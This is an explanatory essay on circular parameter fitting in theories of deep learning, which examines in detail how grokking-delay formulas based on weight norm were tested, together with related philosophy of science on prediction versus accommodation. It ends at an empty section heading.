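# Circular parameter fitting in theoretical explanations of deep learning phenomena

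## What circular fitting is and how to recognise it

Circular parameter fitting is an error in which researchers use an outcome to estimate a theory's key parameter, then count the theory's match with that same outcome as evidence for it. Philosophers and statisticians have long argued over this general problem. It is particularly relevant to deep learning, where several well-known theories depend on a single number, such as a critical size of the weights, an exponent or an effective complexity.

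### Four phenomena and the terms they need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Researchers hold back part of the data to see whether the network has learned anything general. The training loss is measured on the examples used for training, and the test loss on the held-back examples. Usually both fall together until the network begins to memorise its training examples. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* explains that the test loss then starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, and engineers stop the run.

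Training runs with otherwise identical settings can differ if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine each run's random choices. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's parameters and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Many training recipes include weight decay, which keeps the norm down by shrinking every parameter by a small fraction at each step.

Grokking is good performance on unseen data that arrives long after the network has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock face with 97 hours). The network was nearly perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get everything right. This run left out weight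 decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. In other runs, adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Because weight decay shrinks the weights, their size is an obvious place to look for a theory. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), for example, ties the delay to the ratio between the squared weight norm at memorisation and the squared norm afterwards.

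In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model grows or trains longer. The peak tends to sit near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can just fit all its training data. Textbooks instead describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as it starts to overfit. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the double descent shape appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure. A theory of double descent therefore depends a good deal on how it measures complexity.

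A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls with model size, data or computing power. The common form is a power law plus a constant:

L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the floor that the loss approaches but does not go below, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger has about half as much loss above the floor, whatever the starting size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list scaling laws as simple empirical laws, alongside Kepler's and Ohm's. In practice, researchers obtain E, A and α by fitting the curve to finished runs.

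An emergent ability is a skill, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, that appears abruptly as models grow or train longer. Researchers disagree about how much of the jump comes from a sudden change in the model and how much from the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. Explanations of emergence tend to include a threshold above which the skill appears.

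### The key quantity and its five possible sources

A theory's key quantity is the number its prediction depends on. In the cases above it is a norm, a measure of complexity, an exponent or a threshold, and for each we should ask where the number came from.

Suppose a driver covers 240 kilometres in three hours, and a friend explains the three hours by saying that the car averaged 80 kilometres an hour. The friend worked out that speed from the trip's duration, so the explanation would have fitted any duration. If the trip had taken five hours, the friend would have said 48. Speed does determine how long a journey takes, and the same formula would predict the duration if the speed came from a source other than the trip time.

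| Source of the key quantity | The speed of the car | A counterpart in deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Defined by the outcome | Distance divided by the time taken | A threshold defined as the size at which the skill appeared |
| Fitted to the same curve | The speed that best matches positions logged on this trip | An exponent fitted to the loss curve it is meant to explain |
| Read from the same trained network | The speedometer on this trip | The weight norm in the run whose delay is in question |
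| Measured before or outside the run | The speed on earlier trips | A statistic of the dataset, computed before training |
| Fixed by derivation | A speed worked out from engine power and air resistance | An exponent that follows from the mathematics of training |

Defining a parameter by the outcome it is meant to explain provides no evidence for the explanation. Fitting the parameter to the same curve provides a little, because the curve might not have had the assumed shape. For example, if we fit a constant speed to a driver's logged positions and get 80, the fit could have failed, since no constant speed would match the positions if the driver had stopped for lunch. A good fit therefore gives some support to the assumption of steady driving, provided there are many more points than adjustable constants, but it doesn't support any explanation of why the speed was 80.

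Circularity is hardest to judge when a quantity is measured on the same trained network whose behaviour it is meant to explain. A speedometer measures speed without using the arrival time, and a reading from the first ten minutes of a trip can forecast when the car will arrive. But the average of the readings over the whole trip must equal distance divided by time, within the instrument's error, so using that average to explain the arrival time is circular. The same thing can happen with a weight norm. Its calculation uses no test data, but if researchers record it at the step where test accuracy rises sharply, they have used the outcome to choose when to measure it.

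A value obtained before or outside the run is an independent measurement as long as nobody used the outcome to get it. Deriving the value can be even better, because then there is nothing to estimate. But a theorist who knows the observed exponent can still fit the derivation to it without saying so, by trying different simplifying assumptions until they get that exponent. Simon and colleagues seem aware of this risk. They accept interim assumptions about weights and dynamics as useful tools, but ask theorists to eventually explain those assumptions from first principles too.

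### Calibration is legitimate

None of this forbids fitting. Most good theories contain constants that nobody can deduce, and scientists find them by measurement. The philosopher of science John Worrall gives a clean example from nineteenth-century optics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. It does imply that when such light passes through two slits a distance d apart and falls on a screen at distance D, the first bright fringe lies at a distance X from the centre, where

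λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

and λ is the wavelength. Everything on the right can be measured with ordinary instruments. A physicist who computes λ this way and then announces that the theory fits the two-slit fringes has a circular fit. A physicist who carries the same λ, unchanged, to an experiment with a single slit has a test, as Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, explains, because the single-slit pattern could now come out wrong.

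Calibration in deep learning likewise means fitting a constant on some runs and using it unchanged on others. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the theory when the two sets of runs differ more. Changing only the random seed is a weak out-of-sample test, since success mainly shows that the result didn't depend on one starting point. Testing on a new dataset, or on a model a hundred times larger, gives the theory much more opportunity to fail.

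### Three checks

The most revealing question about a reported agreement is what the formula would have yielded if the theory were false. Similarly, the philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Jeffares and van der Schaar showed the need for this check by building a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the parameters of trained networks to whole numbers and counted the primes among them. The count, which used no test labels, tracked test performance in a double descent experiment and in a grokking experiment, averaged over ten seeds. These results could be cited as support for a theory that training favours prime-valued weights.

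Their appendix explains why the prime count tracks performance. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small parameters contains few primes. In the grokking run, the parameters start small and grow later in training, as test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, the count also rises because larger networks have more parameters. The prime count would have tracked performance whether or not primes had anything to do with it. The circularity, if it can be called that, comes from selecting a quantity because it tracks the outcome, rather than computing it from the outcome, as when a speed is computed from a journey time. Simon and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a run, but with so many quantities available, a patient search will nearly always find one that moves with the outcome.

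A second check compares the theory with a baseline, a simple prediction made without it. For the journey, the baseline might be the driver's average time over the last ten trips. For grokking, it might be a curve that continues a trend reported by Power and colleagues. On a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on roughly 25–30% of the data, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. A theory of the delay on that task ought to predict it better than the curve does. Neuroscience studies have often skipped this kind of comparison. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that over a decade more than three thousand studies were affected by a form of circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as new discovery. It recommends testing each proposed discovery against benchmark models that already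 contain the known facts.

It also matters whether researchers chose their analysis before they saw the data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* describes a study in which a treatment leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged. The researchers then split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones have become more active. Noise alone can produce this, since a neuron that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will tend to be nearer its normal rate at the second. Usually it is harder to see that a choice was made after looking at the data. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises one early paper for admitting that its authors chose their time windows after looking at the brain waves, and notes that researchers often alternate between plotting and testing for months until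 they lose track of which came first.

Deep learning researchers make many choices that they could adjust after seeing the data to make a theory fit. They decide what accuracy counts as having grokked (Power and colleagues used 99%), which failed seeds to leave out, and over what range of model sizes to fit a power law. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration for research on phenomena like these, which means publishing a prediction and its scoring rule before the data exist. This fixes the choices in advance, but it doesn't help when the prediction is true by definition, such as a prediction that the average speed on each trip will equal distance divided by time.

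### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for building a theory to fit evidence that is already known, and they have long disagreed about whether successful prediction supports a theory more strongly. Karl Popper thought that, to support a theory, a predicted result should be unknown or unexpected when the theory appears. This standard fits poorly with how people judge Einstein's general relativity, which accounted for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades, yet nearly everyone regards that success as strong evidence for the theory.

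In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a different criterion, which others later named use-novelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, however old the evidence is. On Zahar's reading, Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so the orbit counts as use-novel evidence for it. Historians dispute this reading, as Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field*. By the same standard, a theory devised this year can draw support from grokking curves published in 2022 if its author did not need them to set its constants.

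The criterion drew two objections. The first is that it makes evidence depend on biography, because if two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same data would support it for one and not for the other. Worrall answers that the criterion depends on whether anyone needed the data to arrive at the theory, which is a fact about the theory's structure and not about its author. The second objection is that data used to construct a hypothesis sometimes give it excellent support. Mayo's example is the average test score of the students in her class. She computes it from their scores, which also establish it beyond reasonable doubt. Mayo (2014) therefore takes a case-by-case approach to double-counting, in which data help to construct a hypothesis and then serve as evidence for it.

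Worrall deals with such cases by distinguishing support for a general theory from conditional support, which depends on already accepting that theory. Given the wave theory, the two-slit fringes establish the wavelength of sodium light, but they give a person who doubts the wave theory no reason to adopt it. He compares this to a creationist who decides that God placed fossil-like patterns in the rocks. The fossils support that version of creationism over other versions, but they do not support creationism itself. Similarly, the data behind a fitted scaling curve can determine the exponent precisely for somebody who already accepts the power law and a given explanation of it, without supporting the explanation itself.

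Unconditional support, which extends to the general theory, can come from a new experiment, as with the single slit. Worrall also allows it when a known fact follows naturally from a theory's central idea. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's system explains this directly, because the Earth periodically overtakes them, whereas Ptolemy's needed extra circles tailored to the observations. Worrall adds that both systems had to take many of their exact figures from observations. A proposed mechanism for grokking might likewise gain support from implying that a delay exists, but none from matching its length in steps.

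Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the trouble elsewhere. Data contain noise, and a theory adjusted to fit all of it will predict new data badly. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method of fitting does nothing to guard against this. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

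where k is the number of adjustable parameters, so that each extra parameter has to earn its place. In their example, Penny proposes a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything first. If both arrive at the same theory, or if one can compute the two scores and compare them, Penny's foresight adds nothing. It becomes informative when outsiders cannot tell how the theories were made, because it is then a sign that Penny did not overfit.

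This is persuasive for curves, but the count k is easier to manipulate than it looks. Douglas and Magnus observe that an elaborate polynomial becomes a model with a single free parameter if one fixes all the other coefficients, and no formal rule determines when that is legitimate. A theory of deep learning with one official constant may likewise depend on a threshold, a fitting range and a metric that researchers chose after looking at the plots but did not count as parameters.

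Some philosophers deny that prediction has any special merit. John Maynard Keynes called its peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary" because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and those grounds support it. Colin Howson agrees, and argues that a theory with its free parameter set to a particular value claims more than the same theory with the parameter left open, so it starts out less probable. If a rival that starts out as probable as the open theory implies the evidence without any adjustment, the rival ends up at least as well supported as the adjusted theory. Worrall disagrees with Howson about whether it matters that evidence was used to build a theory, but agrees that the order in which theory and evidence appeared is irrelevant in itself. Steele and Werndl (2018), in *Model-selection theory*, also argue that a blanket ban on double-counting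 is too crude, using climate models as their example.

Worrall, Howson, and Hitchcock and Sober disagree less in practice than it seems. They all penalise a theory in some way for the freedom to adjust it to the evidence, and none of them thinks the timing of a prediction matters in itself. A prediction recorded before the data existed is still useful because it shows that the data did not influence the choice of a constant, which readers can rarely check otherwise.

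## Grokking delay predicted from the weight norm

In most experiments with weight decay, a network memorises its training data with large weights and generalises later with smaller ones. An obvious explanation of the delay is that weight decay needs time to shrink the weights to some critical norm. How much this explains depends on how researchers obtain that norm.

### The critical norm in Omnigrok

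Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, gave this idea its standard form. They trained networks while holding the weight norm constant, by rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the final losses against the norm. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, which gives an L-shaped curve. Test loss followed a U, with its lowest point near a norm they called w_c. A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds a solution that fits the training data, and after that the training loss gives it almost no reason to move. Only weight decay still acts. If it shrinks the norm at rate γ from a starting value w₀, the norm reaches w_c after a time

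t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

The value of w_c comes from the test loss in separate runs at fixed norms, not from the delay, so it could serve as an independent measurement in a forecast of the delay. Liu and colleagues mostly tested the formula's implication that halving the weight decay should double the time to generalise, which doesn't require a value for w_c. For a small transformer learning modular addition, this held over roughly two orders of magnitude of weight decay, although some seeds were consistently slower than others. For a network learning handwritten digits from 1,000 images, it held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the network generalised sooner than the formula implies.

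They also used the theory to create and remove grokking. Enlarging the initial weights delayed generalisation on digits, film reviews and molecules, where grokking doesn't normally occur. Holding the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value made training and test accuracy rise almost together. These experiments could easily have failed, so they are good evidence that the norm has something to do with the delay. But we can't work out from them how many steps the delay should last.

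Later mathematical work supports the 1/γ timescale without fitting any parameters. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Muşat (2025) considers a model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, the model soon reaches roughly (0, 2), which gives the right answer for that sum but the wrong answer for most others. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of solutions that still give 2 until they are near (1, 1), where the weights are smallest and the model adds correctly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove a similar result for general losses. When weight decay is very small, training first fits the data and then, after a time inversely proportional to the weight decay, the weights start to drift slowly towards smaller values.

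The toy example also shows a problem with any formula that predicts the delay from only the starting and final norms. The squared norm falls from 4 towards 2 without reaching it, while the error on new sums keeps shrinking. When the model counts as having generalised therefore depends on the error threshold we choose. A stricter threshold lengthens the delay, but the ratio of 4 to 2 stays the same.

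### A formula that can return the elapsed time

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from March 2026, states the delay as

T_grok − T_mem = (1/γ) log(V_mem / V_post)

T_mem is the first step at which accuracy on the training data reaches 99%, and T_grok is the first step at which accuracy on the held-back data does. V is the squared weight norm, measured at memorisation and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which it shrinks. The paper derives the formula up to a constant factor and compares it with 293 training runs, nearly all of which use AdamW, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

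Suppose the squared norm really does decay exponentially after memorisation, so that V(t) = V_mem e^(−γt), with t counted from T_mem. Now stop at any step s, for any reason, and put the norm at that step into the formula:

(1/γ) log(V_mem / V(s)) = (1/γ) log(e^(γs)) = s

The formula returns the time elapsed when the norm was measured. If we use the norm from the moment the network groks, we get the grokking delay, but the formula would work equally well for a norm measured at any other time. The agreement therefore shows only that the norm decayed exponentially, not why the network generalised when it did.

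The paper comes close to this situation because both inputs come from the run whose delay is in question. Training stopped early once a network had grokked, so the final norm dates from after the event and often not long after it. To get γ, the authors fitted the curve

V(t) = Aρᵗ + C

to the squared norm between memorisation and grokking, and set γ = 1 − ρ. The length of that fitting window is the delay itself. The curve fits extremely well, with an average R² of 0.999 over ten seeds, but this is evidence about how the weights shrink. The paper's own list of limitations acknowledges that it treats both norms as observations and can't yet predict them from the task.

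The formula is only approximately an identity, because V_post is measured after grokking rather than exactly at it, and the fitted curve levels off at C instead of decaying to zero. The formula can therefore disagree with the data, and often does.

### The correlation of 0.91

The paper's main evidence for the norm ratio is a correlation of 0.91 between the formula's value and the measured delay across 49 runs on modular addition, with seven moduli from 53 to 127 and seven seeds for each. As the modulus grows, the norm at memorisation falls and the norm after grokking rises, so the formula's value falls, and the measured delay happens to fall too.

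Any quantity that changes steadily with the modulus would correlate with the delay in such an experiment, so the modulus itself is a natural baseline. Across the seven average delays in the paper's table, the delay has a correlation of −0.98 with the modulus and 0.97 with the formula's prediction (own calculation). The modulus alone therefore tracks the delay as closely as a formula that uses two measured norms. A high correlation also doesn't show that the formula predicts the size of the change. From the smallest modulus to the largest, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6, while the formula's prediction fell by a factor of only 1.7.

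According to the captions, the printed predictions use the fitted γ, which is about 0.0014 per step. But the numbers match a fixed rate of 0.002 (own calculation). Weight decay alone would produce this rate at these settings, because each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.001 and so shrinks their squares by a fraction of about 0.002. The discrepancy may be a simple mistake in the captions. A fixed rate would be less circular than a fitted one, but then the published comparison wouldn't test the formula as described.

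### Ten seeds with the same settings

A fairer test of the norm ratio is whether the formula predicts longer delays for slower runs when the modulus and all other settings are fixed. The paper reports the necessary figures for ten seeds at modulus 97. The delays averaged 1,000 steps, and the predictions averaged 1,251.

| Method (own calculations from the ten seeds) | Average error |
|---|---|
| The formula, as printed | 31% |
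| The formula, after dividing out its average overshoot | 16% |
| The mean of the other nine seeds | 13% |
| The mean of all ten seeds | 12% |

The correlation between predicted and observed delays is about 0.015. The comparison unfairly favors always guessing the mean delay, because that mean is calculated from the same seeds it is tested on, but leaving out the seed being predicted barely changes the result.

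The recorded times are multiples of 200 steps, so five of the ten delays are exactly 1,000, and rounding hides some real differences. With only ten runs, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. If we reconstruct the predictions with each seed's own fitted rate, as the captions describe, the correlation rises to about 0.33, but the average prediction rises to nearly 1,800 steps and the average error to over 80%. The data are therefore compatible with a modest link between the norm and a seed's delay, but they give no support for using the formula to predict that delay.

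The paper cites seed 49 as confirmation that the theory tracks the norm ratio, but that network's actual delay was 1,000 steps, exactly the average. The formula predicted 988 steps, the shortest of its ten predictions, because the network memorised late, after weight decay had already lowered its norm. The prediction was accurate because the formula overestimates the delay of a typical run by about a quarter and gave a lower number here.

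### Predictions that need no final norm

The law also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each training step), as long as the norms stay the same. Researchers choose both settings before training starts, so this part of the theory isn't circular. *Omnigrok* had already tested this prediction for weight decay.

Cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 should multiply the delay by ten if the norms stay the same. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that the average grokking time rose only about sixfold, from 2,100 steps to 12,700. The paper attributes the whole difference to changes in the norms, but putting its measured norms into the formula gives a factor of about 8.5 (own calculation). Grokking time also includes the time spent memorising, which the formula doesn't cover. The paper's other figures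 imply that the delay alone rose about twelvefold. If so, including the norms made the prediction worse, because it lowered the predicted factor from 10 to about 8.5.

The prediction fails more clearly for the learning rate. If grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, their product should be constant. Instead, it rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, so a learning rate 20 times smaller made grokking take about 119 times as long. The paper nevertheless counts this as a confirmation because a linear fit of grokking time against the inverse learning rate has an R² of 0.92. That R² depends mostly on the two slowest settings. At the two highest learning rates, the fitted line gives negative grokking times (own calculation).

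The same check works across tasks. At modulus 97, the delay for multiplication was about 3.5 times the delay for addition. The larger norm ratio accounts for a factor of only 1.2, although the paper attributes the difference directly to it.

| Change in the experiment | Observed | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus from 127 to 53 | Delay × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| Weight decay from 1 to 0.1 | Delay × 12, grokking time × 6 | × 8.5 |
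| Learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 | Grokking time × 119 | × 20, with fixed norms |
| Addition to multiplication | Delay × 3.5 | × 1.2 |

Comparing factors favors the formula because the unknown constant in front of it cancels out. Even so, in every row the formula predicts the correct direction of change but the wrong size.

The paper also reports success in predicting when grokking will not happen, but its theory did not rule out other outcomes. On a task called sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few hidden bits of the input, the norm rose during training and the networks generalised as soon as they memorised. That fits the law, since there was no gap for weight decay to close. But the norms before and after were also about equal at a weight decay of 0.001, where no network generalised within 15,000 steps, and at a weight decay of 2, where three of ten generalised after an average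 of more than 40,000 steps. The formula gives a delay of roughly zero in all three cases. To accommodate the last two, the paper adds that weight decay must be strong enough to act in the time available and weak enough to let the network memorise with large weights. Both conditions are sensible, but they make equal norms compatible with immediate generalisation, very late generalisation or none.

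### Forecasts made before the network groks

The paper proposes removing the circularity by forecasting the delay at memorisation, without using the time at which the network groks. The procedure measures V_mem, fits the curve Aρᵗ + C to the norm over roughly the next 100 steps, takes the fitted floor C as an estimate of V_post, and computes the delay.

Over 60 seeds with the same settings, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average. The paper attributes this error to chance differences between seeds, but those can't be the main cause, because 57 of the 60 forecasts were too long, by an average nearly equal to the whole error. Delays vary by about 19% around their mean, so always guessing the mean would be off by only roughly 15% (own estimate, assuming a normal distribution).

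Part of the reason may lie in the algebra. A curve that levels off at C never reaches C, so the time it needs to get to V_post is infinite. The formula gives a finite answer because it assumes that the norm decays towards zero and passes V_post on the way. Substituting the predicted time into the fitted curve shows what the forecast actually picks out:

V = C (2 − C / V_mem)

With typical values of 3,900 for V_mem and 300 for C, the forecast marks the moment when the squared norm falls to about 577, nearly twice the floor. Nothing in the theory implies that a network should generalise at that point.

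In May, the same four authors published a better version, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It replaces V_post with a threshold at which accuracy on held-back data jumps. It estimates the threshold and a correction to the rate from one combination of settings, then keeps both fixed for 26 runs with other learning rates, weight decays and moduli. The average error was 17.7% over delays that differed by a factor of up to 41, and delays vary by about 20% between seeds anyway. The law therefore passed an out-of-sample test. The error rose only to 23.3% over 46 runs that included other tasks and network designs.

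The test provides less clear evidence about the norm. In a separate analysis, Truong and colleagues found that the logarithm of the norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation in delays, with a fitted exponent of −0.91 where the law requires 1. Learning rate and weight decay did far better, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.99. Most of the 41-fold range may therefore come from settings the researchers chose. The law needs to outperform a rule without the norm, which takes the delay from one combination of settings and scales it by learning rate and weight decay. If that rule does equally well on the 26 runs, the threshold has contributed nothing to the prediction.

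The rate is also a problem, because the two papers disagree about it. The March paper fitted a value of about 0.0014 and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking of the weights. The May paper finds that AdamW slows it by a factor of about four, which would mean a rate near 0.0005 at the same settings. The networks are similar, but only the March fit allowed the norm to level off. A constant that changes threefold with the choice of curve can still be useful for forecasting if everyone uses the same curve, but it is hard to regard as a physical property of the network.

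The May paper also includes a small experiment that froze the norm or removed weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of the six networks changed in this way grokked, whereas all three untouched networks did. This is a different kind of evidence because the experiment directly changes the supposed cause.

### Holding the norm at chosen values

In June, three of the four authors and a new colleague extended that intervention in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026). They first trained a small network on modular addition without constraining its weight norm, and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%, which they call the critical norm. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same data, but from a fixed point after memorisation they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple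 of the critical norm. They used four multiples and four learning rates, with 16 seeds for each combination.

The network grokked at every norm they tried, but the time it needed changed enormously. At the lowest learning rate, the median was 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm, 4,077 at the critical norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.30 times. Over most of this range the grokking time follows

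T_grok ∝ e^(αρ)

where ρ is the multiple and α is about 7.5. Raising the held norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubles the wait.

The critical norm is circular as an explanation because it is defined using the moment of grokking. Its apparent constancy is also weak evidence of a threshold. At modulus 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) similarly reports, as evidence of a threshold, that five networks with very different delays grokked at norms whose standard deviation was only about 15% of their mean. But in those runs grokking came near the bottom of the norm's decline, where the norm hardly changes, so any event that happened late enough would occur at about the same norm, whatever its cause.

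The clamping experiment doesn't depend on any of this. It uses the critical norm only as a unit of measurement, so expressing the held norms in another unit wouldn't change the grokking times. Fitting α to the results doesn't affect the causal claim either, because the networks in each comparison had the same starting weights, data and history up to the intervention, and differed afterwards in the held norm. Networks held at exactly the critical norm grokked at about the normal time, so constant rescaling doesn't by itself explain the delay at higher norms. The experiment therefore establishes that a high norm delays grokking in this kind of network.

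It also rules out the simplest version of the threshold theory, in which a network groks only once its norm falls to a particular value. Networks held 30% above that value still grokked if they trained for long enough. At the lowest learning rate, none grokked within 20,000 steps. The authors had concluded from an earlier experiment with the same step limit that a high norm prevents grokking altogether. The six frozen networks in the May paper may have needed more training.

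When the authors rescaled the norm once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical value, and then let training continue freely, grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. If reaching the critical norm were enough to trigger grokking, the networks set at or below it should have generalised almost immediately. Instead, training pulled the norm back to its usual course. So grokking time depends on the norm over a long stretch of training, which is a problem for any formula that uses only the norm at memorisation.

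The exponent has been tested less than the causal effect. The experiment was repeated with five moduli, but at the smallest one the network failed to grok when its norm was held low, so only four contribute to the fit. Separate fits gave exponents that fell from 7.92 to 7.07 as the modulus increased. Applied to the other three moduli, the exponent from modulus 59 predicts the slowdown between 0.85 and 1.15 times the critical norm to within about 14% (own calculation). That is a respectable result over a narrow range of moduli. Extrapolating to higher norms works less well. At modulus 41, the fitted curve predicts about 100,000 steps for a norm 30% above critical, but the network needed 39,000.

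For a small attention model, the exponent was about 15, or twice as large. A researcher who wants to predict the delay in a new design would have to run the clamping experiment on it first. The exponential shape seems to carry over, but no one has derived the exponent, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the norm doesn't set the network's output

The attention model with an exponent of 15 lacked LayerNorm, a standard transformer component that rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. With LayerNorm, the effect largely disappeared. The total norm at grokking was no longer constant, and clamping any one group of weights delayed grokking by a factor of two at most. This makes sense because doubling the weights that feed into a LayerNorm barely changes its output, so the total norm has little effect on what the network computes. Only the final layer of weights, which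 comes after the last LayerNorm, kept a nearly constant norm at grokking.

This affects how far the result extends, since most modern transformers use some such normalisation. It also helps with an objection from Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), who argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that what matters is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. A step of a given length turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so shrinking the weights speeds up learning even if their size has no direct effect on the output. When Lyle and colleagues held the norm fixed in networks with normalisation, the networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, which otherwise required a large weight decay.

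That explanation can't account for the clamping results in networks without normalisation. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the grokking delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the held norm, while raising the norm by about 50% at the lowest learning rate lengthened the delay 19-fold. If the norm acted only through the relative size of the updates, changing the learning rate should have mattered more. The two findings are compatible if the norm has a strong direct effect where it controls the output scale and acts mainly through the effective learning rate where it doesn't.

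Even without normalisation, the result has limits. Holding the norm low speeds up grokking about as much as stronger weight decay does, so Truong and colleagues don't claim that a low norm has a separate effect. On sparse parity, weaker weight decay could also reach the high norms, and clamping gave the same delays as weak weight decay. They suggest that parity has many general solutions with different norms whereas modular addition has essentially one, but they haven't tested this.

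### Grokking while the norm rises

Several experiments show grokking without a fall in the weight norm. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay. The network grokked even though its norm increased during training. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing how strongly the network relied on its initial features before learning new ones. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) also report modular arithmetic networks that generalise without weight decay while their norm grows continuously. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists another case, by Golechha, on handwritten digits with a modified loss.

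In these runs the norm after grokking is larger than the norm at memorisation, so the delay formula gives a negative number. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* avoids the contradiction by limiting its claims to training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. This restriction is legitimate, but it means that shrinking weights can't be the general cause of grokking. Explanations in which weight decay favours the internal circuit that needs the smallest weights face the same difficulty.

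These examples don't contradict the clamping result, which concerns how quickly a network groks. A network that groks while its norm rises could still have grokked sooner at a lower norm. Training without weight decay while holding the norm at several fixed values would test this. It would also separate the effect of the norm from that of weight decay more cleanly than the existing experiments, which always take the critical norm from a run with weight decay.

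## Grokking accounts that made new predictions

Forecasting a grokking delay from the weight norm usually requires a number taken from the run being forecast. Several other accounts of grokking avoid this, some by predicting new behaviour without an exact value for their key quantity, and others by computing that quantity before training starts.

### Two competing circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a network that groks contains two kinds of internal mechanism, or circuit. One memorises the training examples, and the other works out the answer by a general rule. Each circuit gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and a higher logit for the right answer lowers the loss. Larger weights produce larger logits, but weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore eventually favours the more efficient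 circuit, which produces a given logit with a smaller weight norm.

On this account, a network groks if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker, then gradually shifts its weight norm to the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables in place of the circuits, and test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when they gave both tables the same learning speed, it fell at once. Varma and colleagues set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation shows that the argument is coherent but isn't evidence about real networks.

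*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* points out that this reverses the causal order in *Omnigrok*: the norm can fall because the network has found a way to get the right answers with smaller weights.

The new predictions come from an argument about dataset size. A general rule for adding numbers covers any new example, so its efficiency shouldn't depend on how much data there is. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need more norm as the data grows. Memorising should then be more efficient for very small datasets and generalising more efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between where they are equally efficient. Weight decay strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient, so it shouldn't affect the critical size.

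### Four predictions and their tests

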